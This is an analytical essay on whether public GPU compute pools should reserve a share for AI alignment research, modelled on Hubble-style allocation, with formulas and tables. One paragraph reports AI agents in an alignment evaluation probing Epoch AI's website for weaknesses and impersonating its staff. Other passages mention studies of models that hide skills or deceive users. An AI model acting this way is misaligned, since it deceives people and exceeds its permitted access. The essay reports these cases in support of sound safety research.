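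Most of the world's AI computing power is outside any public pool. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Our latest work*, a list of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Renting the 8 million GPU-hours in the British call would cost $23.6 million, which is what Anthropic spent about every five hours that quarter. Hubble's director controls most of the world's capacity for some kinds of observation. The director of a compute pool, by contrast, can influence what university and non-profit researchers do but has almost no effect on how AI companies divide their computing.

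The strongest models are private too. Researchers can run an open-weight model on a pool's GPUs, but they can use the leading companies' models only on those companies' terms. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had unusually close access to Anthropic. Anthropic still redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers. Even a million free GPU-hours would not give an outside team that much access. Like Hubble time, access to a private model has only one supplier. Computing time is comparable only when no rented machine can do the job, as was true of Anton.

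### What a yearly round costs

A galaxy that Hubble can't observe this year will look the same next year, but an AI model may be obsolete by then. METR tracks progress by a model's time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines as the time people typically need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time horizon on METR's mostly software tasks is now doubling about every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase in a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year.

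An idea that occurs to a researcher at a random time waits, on average, half the interval between deadlines, and then waits for the pool to make its decision. The table applies the two trends to three arrangements:

| Arrangement | Average wait | Growth in time horizon | Fall in cost of a given score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly deadline, eight months to start (like INCITE) | 14 months | 15-fold | 20-fold |
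| Yearly deadline, 38 days to start (the British call, if it were annual) | 7 months | 4-fold | 5-fold |
| Quarterly deadline, 38 days to start | 3 months | 1.7-fold | 1.8-fold |

These figures don't mean that a delayed project loses that much of its value. A method for finding hidden faults may work on later models, and a proof stays valid. A study of how often a particular model deceives its users loses value much faster, because most people may have stopped using that model by the time the team gets its compute hours.

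Some projects can also avoid needing pool time by waiting for prices to fall. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, a newer model did as well for $0.0004 per question. An experiment that needed ten million answers of that quality would have cost $3 million at first and $4,000 later. A team that needs the newest models can't save money this way, because each new level of performance is expensive when it first appears.

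The trends may exaggerate how much a delay matters. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that prices fall only five- to tenfold a year, and some AI companies may be selling below cost. Both figures also concern the cost of running models, which may not be the main expense for a team that trains its own. On the pace of progress, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on METR's measure with figures from inside AI companies. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the forecasts are 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Real research is messier than a benchmark, so a study of how people use AI at work may go out of date more slowly than the table suggests.

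A pool can reduce the damage without reviewing proposals every week. It could approve a question and a method but let the team choose the model on the day work starts. It could also hold several small rounds a year instead of one large one, though each would have fewer applicants to compare.

### Whether people, money or models run short first

Alignment studies differ in what limits them. Researchers who trace a model's internal calculations can use an open-weight model, and mainly need GPUs and people who can interpret the results. Those who study the newest commercial models need the companies' permission or money for access. Others compare models with people, whom they have to pay. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and easily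 cost a million dollars. The same money would rent about 340,000 hours on an H100, but free GPU time would not replace the specialists' work.

AI agents that do research can make computing, rather than researchers' time, the main limit on a project. Two researchers who can design, run and check ten experiments a year, at 4,000 GPU-hours each, could use at most 40,000 GPU-hours, which is below the British call's minimum. If agents wrote the code and ran the experiments, the same two people might manage 40 a year. They would then need 160,000 GPU-hours, plus whatever the agents use, and might well run out of computing before they run out of time.

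Agents already seem to be speeding up research inside AI companies. METR found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the finding and says most of the acceleration probably came from AI doing research. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) takes this as evidence that extra research labour can roughly double the pace of progress before a shortage of computing limits it, though a shortage may limit it later. Anthropic has far more computing than a university, so an academic group with equally good agents would probably run short much sooner, which is a good argument for giving it access to a pool.

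Agents are weaker at the judgement that alignment research often requires. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, a common task in the field, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI tried six leading models on its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees. People still have to decide which of the 40 experiments are worth running and whether to believe the results. For now, agents probably increase demand for computing most among teams that already have experienced researchers.

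A pool should therefore offer more than computing hours. The best agents run on their makers' machines, so a team that depends on them needs both GPUs and credits to pay for the agents. A newcomer may also need time to hire someone, but the UK government did not let winners of its open access call delay their start significantly. That rule keeps the machine busy and gets results sooner, but it also favors teams that already have staff, which are probably the most able to find computing elsewhere.

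### How much additional computing a share produces

A reserved share of 20% does not give alignment research an extra 20% of the pool, because some alignment projects would have won time anyway. Other teams could have rented the hours, and some projects will be relabelled work. A simple formula subtracts all three:

additional alignment computing = (s − s₀) × H × (1 − d) × (1 − r)

H is the pool's total GPU-hours, s is the reserved share, and s₀ is the share that alignment projects would win in open competition. The variable d is the fraction of the extra hours that the winners could have obtained elsewhere, and r is the fraction of the remaining hours that goes to relabelled work.

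Suppose H is 8 million GPU-hours, as in the British call, and s = 0.20, s₀ = 0.05, d = 0.3 and r = 0.2. The values other than H are invented, since nobody appears to have measured s₀, d or r for alignment research. The reservation moves 15% of the pool, or 1.2 million GPU-hours, to alignment projects. Subtracting the 30% available elsewhere leaves 840,000, and subtracting the 20% of the remainder that is relabelled work leaves 672,000.

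At $2.95 an hour, the additional computing is worth $1.98 million. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives a transaction price of $2.74 and, for mid-October, a median advertised price of $3.53, so the value could reasonably be anywhere from $1.84 million to $2.37 million. But to provide this computing, the pool has to take 1.2 million hours from other subjects, worth $3.54 million at $2.95 an hour. Each additional hour of alignment computing therefore costs about $5.27.

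The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others as they were:

| Input changed | Additional GPU-hours | Value at $2.95 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 672,000 | $1.98 million |
| Pool of 4 million hours | 336,000 | $0.99 million |
| Pool of 16 million hours | 1,344,000 | $3.96 million |
| Reserved share of 10% | 224,000 | $0.66 million |
| Reserved share of 30% | 1,120,000 | $3.30 million |
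| Open share of 0% | 896,000 | $2.64 million |
| Open share of 15% | 224,000 | $0.66 million |
| Nothing available elsewhere | 960,000 | $2.83 million |
| 80% available elsewhere | 192,000 | $0.57 million |
| No relabelling | 840,000 | $2.48 million |
| Half relabelled | 420,000 | $1.24 million |

If alignment projects would win 15% of the pool in open competition, a 20% reservation achieves only a third as much as in the original example. If they would win 20% or more, it achieves nothing. Several moderately bad values can reduce the result as much as one extreme value. For example, s₀ = 0.10, d = 0.6 and r = 0.4 give 192,000 hours, the same as when 80% of the hours are available elsewhere.

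Relabelling and outside access may also overlap. Suppose 30% of the extra hours go to teams that could have rented them and 20% go to relabelled projects. If all the relabelled projects belong to those teams, 30% of the extra hours are not additional, which leaves 840,000 that are. If none do, the share rises to 50%, which leaves 600,000. The original 672,000 lies between these because the formula treats the two problems as independent.

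A director could estimate the inputs before committing to a large share. To find s₀, the pool could hold an open round and then have specialists identify the alignment projects among the winners, including any that applicants had presented as tools for science. To estimate d, it could follow rejected alignment teams for a year and see which ran the same experiments on other machines. The value of d will probably depend on project size, since a team is more likely to find $147,500 than $4 million. The fraction r is the hardest to measure because it requires a judgement about what each team would otherwise have done.

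The Center for AI Safety's cluster used at most about 29,000 GPU-hours for each paper it supported in 2024. At that rate, 672,000 GPU-hours would be enough for about 23 papers, but only if there are people with the time and ideas to write them.

### Who decides what counts

An alignment share could adapt Hubble's two-part test for ultraviolet proposals. A project would qualify if its main result would help people make AI systems do what they intend or keep those systems under oversight, and if the project would not be worth doing without that result. A team that trains a model to hide a skill, then tests whether auditors can find it, would pass both parts. A team that wants to speed up training and adds a short test of whether the model refuses harmful requests would fail the second part, because the project would still be worth doing without the added test.

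The first part is much harder to check than a wavelength. Staff can read an instrument setting from a Hubble proposal, but a list of GPU jobs doesn't show why someone ran them. Someone has to judge the purpose, and every option has a drawback. Applicants know their work best but gain from judging it generously. A pool's staff can be consistent but may not know the field. Alignment specialists can recognise a familiar experiment under a new name but may dismiss approaches they dislike. A body such as Britain's AI Security Institute has the expertise, but it would sometimes judge projects that compete with its own.

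Two specialists with different approaches could classify each project independently before anyone grades it, with a third to settle disagreements. They could work from a summary that describes the experiment without words such as "alignment" or "safety". If the pool published their reasons, later applicants would learn where the boundary is, but also how to write a proposal that barely qualifies, so the specialists would need to revise their guidance from time to time.

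Even good specialists will make mistakes. Suppose 40 teams tick a box for the reserved share, but only 25 have real alignment projects and the other 15 have relabelled other work. If the specialists exclude 80% of the relabelled projects and wrongly exclude 10% of the real ones, about 22 real projects and three relabelled ones remain. Relabelled work falls from 38% of the candidates to 12%, but two or three real alignment teams lose their priority. These may well be newcomers who describe their ideas in another field's terms, and they should at least be able to compete for the pool's unreserved hours.

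### Checking for relabelling

Checking a project's subject catches projects that aren't alignment research, but not alignment projects that a laboratory had already budgeted for, which the formula counts under d. A pool can look for both kinds by asking applicants for their recent proposals on the same topic and a short account of what they would do without free hours. Some applicants will exaggerate how much they depend on the pool, but a reviewer who sees that a team already has a grant for the same experiment can at least ask about it.

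Applicants have more reason to relabel their projects when the label improves their odds and has no downside. The British open access call did not limit how many applications one organisation could submit. Under the same rule, a large laboratory could apply to a reserved share with every project that has some connection to safety, so it would be sensible to limit applications per research group.

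A pool could also attach obligations that matter most to teams with commercial motives. In Cycle 27, STScI had an initiative for Hubble observations that prepared for the Webb telescope, and it made the data public immediately unless the team asked for a period of exclusive access and reviewers agreed. A compute pool could require alignment teams to release their code and results on similar terms, with an exception for findings that would help attackers. A company that wanted the hours for a product might then rent them instead. The drawback is that an honest company with a good alignment project might do the same.

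After a project ends, auditors could compare what the team did with what it proposed. They would need to allow for honest changes of plan, such as an alignment team trying another alignment experiment when its first one doesn't work. If the team spent most of its hours training a commercial chatbot, the pool could reasonably refuse its next application. Checking one project in five would probably deter many applicants from misusing their hours, at a fifth of the cost of checking them all.

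### Projects that also raise capabilities

Because scores on many safety tests rise with a model's general ability, a pool that rewards improved scores would end up supporting some ordinary product development. It could instead ask how much of the improvement goes beyond what one would expect from the gain in capability:

extra safety gain = ΔS − b × ΔC

ΔS is the rise in the safety score, ΔC is the rise in the capability score, and b is the number of safety points that usually accompany one capability point across existing models. If b is 0.8, a project that raises both scores by ten points has an extra safety gain of two points. A project that raises the safety score by six points and leaves capability unchanged has an extra gain of six, even though its safety score rises less.

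This calculation is useful for comparing similar projects, but it can mislead when models score near the top of a capability test. If the first project's true capability gain is ten points but a nearly saturated test shows only two, its extra safety gain appears to be 8.4, and the work looks much more specific to safety than it is. This risk is growing, since Kinniment and colleagues found that the capabilities they study are becoming harder to measure. The calculation also doesn't work for research that doesn't aim at a score, such as explaining why a model gives a certain answer.

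Excluding every project that might make models more capable would be too strict. A model that understands instructions better is often easier to direct, and researchers may need capable models to help them supervise other models. It would be more practical to ask whether the safety result alone would justify the computing hours. The pool should be reluctant to fund work that an AI company would pay for anyway, because much of that computing would happen without the pool's support.

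A project could also do harm by speeding up AI development, and the number of GPU-hours it uses is a poor guide to that risk. A team might use 50,000 GPU-hours to develop a cheaper training method, which a company that spends billions on computing might then adopt everywhere. Moving the project to the open competition would protect the alignment share but would not prevent the harm. Reviewers would have to consider what would happen if every developer used the method, and might ask the team to limit what it publishes. They could easily be wrong in either direction, since the method might also make large safety experiments affordable.

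### Four ways to reserve the hours

The four designs below have all appeared at older facilities, but they would fail in somewhat different ways in a compute pool.

| Design | Cost to other applicants | How it can fail | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory share | Usually small | Reviewers ignore it | A pool that doesn't know how many good alignment proposals to expect |
| Fixed share | The full difference between s and s₀ | Weak projects win, or GPUs sit idle | A field with a steady supply of good proposals |
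| Discretionary reserve | Small, but hard to predict | The director favours familiar people | Urgent tests of a new model |
| Standing access | Large and long-lasting | A team keeps its hours after its questions have become stale | Secure or repeated experiments |

If an advisory target of 20% raised alignment's actual share from 5% to only 8%, the formula with the earlier values of d and r would give 134,400 additional GPU-hours. The target might still be worthwhile because it requires so few resources and might encourage more alignment researchers to apply. The director could learn how many good proposals exist before making a firmer commitment.

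A fixed share would be easy to add to a competition like the British one, which already gives each review pool its own part of the budget. Alignment applicants could form one pool with 1.6 million GPU-hours and review each other's proposals, so the reviewers would know the subject. But they would all benefit from a broad definition of alignment, which is a good reason for someone else to decide eligibility. The pool would also need a limit on project size, because a single request for the call's maximum of 1.4 million hours would take almost nine tenths of its share.

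Unused computing time can't be saved, so if good alignment projects need only a million of the 1.6 million hours, the director has to release the other 600,000 early enough for other subjects to use them. The deadline for releasing hours should come before the general awards, because a fusion team that hears about spare hours in the last month may not be ready to use them.

A discretionary reserve is much faster. With 5% of the pool, a director could give 50,000 GPU-hours to each of eight teams as soon as a company releases a new model. This suits work that would be out of date by the next deadline, but a director in a hurry will tend to call people they know. Publishing each award and the reasons for it would make favouritism easier to spot. The pool could also pause other projects in an emergency, as the British call allows. That avoids keeping hours idle, but it delays the interrupted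 teams.

Standing access makes most sense when a team's experiments need a lot of preparation. In October 2026, AI agents in an alignment evaluation by a company called Trajectory Labs probed Epoch AI's website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff. They did not access private data, but the incident illustrates why some alignment experiments need a carefully isolated part of a machine. A team that returns every month can reuse the isolated setup, while a team with a single award may spend much of its time building it.

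The team's questions may become outdated before its agreement ends. If the present trend continued, METR's time horizon would double ten times during a three-year commitment. A pool could let the team change its questions freely and check every six months that the work still needs the hours, as ESRF does with its hubs. Part of the pool would still be closed to newcomers.

### Merit alone or a mission

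Someone who favours merit alone would let alignment projects compete with everything else. Applicants would gain nothing by relabelling their work as alignment research, and no official would have to decide which subject society needs most. Reviewers can fund an excellent alignment proposal without a reservation, while reserving time for a weaker one takes computing hours from a better project in medicine or physics.

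Supporters of a mission can reply that at many facilities the balance between subjects depends mostly on how much time researchers request, rather than on committees' judgments of merit, and a new field starts with few researchers to make requests. The British call's priority areas also leave out alignment, so alignment researchers there aren't entering a neutral competition. A consistent defender of merit would answer that the government should drop those priorities instead of adding another.

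The case for a mission is that the market will probably provide too little alignment research. An AI company earns money from a more capable product but pays for only part of the harm its systems cause others. It also has reasons to keep useful safety findings to itself. If capabilities keep advancing quickly, alignment researchers can't wait until their field is large enough to get its share of computing through ordinary demand.

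There are also good objections to this case. Companies pay for some alignment research because customers want systems that follow instructions, so a public pool may support work that they would have funded. The urgency is also uncertain. Naam argues that real research is advancing much more slowly than influential forecasts suggest, and in October 2026 Epoch AI's David Owen and Lynette Bye answered "Not yet" to the question of whether AI can automate AI research. And if the field mainly lacks experienced people, computing time is the wrong thing to reserve. A supporter of the mission might accept all of this and still argue for a modest share as insurance against a small chance of serious harm.

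The formula can make the disagreement more precise. In the original example, researchers in other subjects give up 1.2 million GPU-hours. If they can replace 30% of those elsewhere, their net loss is 840,000 GPU-hours, while alignment research gains 672,000. The reservation is worthwhile only if an additional hour of alignment research is worth at least 1.25 times as much as a lost hour in another subject. With the more pessimistic d = 0.6 and r = 0.4, the required ratio is 2.9.

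Reviewers grade the quality of proposals, not the value of subjects, so their grades can't supply that ratio. The grades do suggest that other subjects' losses will often be modest, because the displaced projects would come from near the cutoff, where committees can barely tell proposals apart. But the alignment projects that replace them would also come from further down the alignment list, and a large reservation might include some that reviewers consider poor.

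Mission supporters can partly answer the objection by setting an end date. Merit supporters may doubt that the date will hold, because by then many teams will depend on the reserved hours and ask to keep them. The director could therefore announce at the start what condition would end the share. For instance, the pool could end a 20% share once alignment projects could win 20% of the hours without priority. The reservation would then have no effect, so dropping it would not take computing away from the field.
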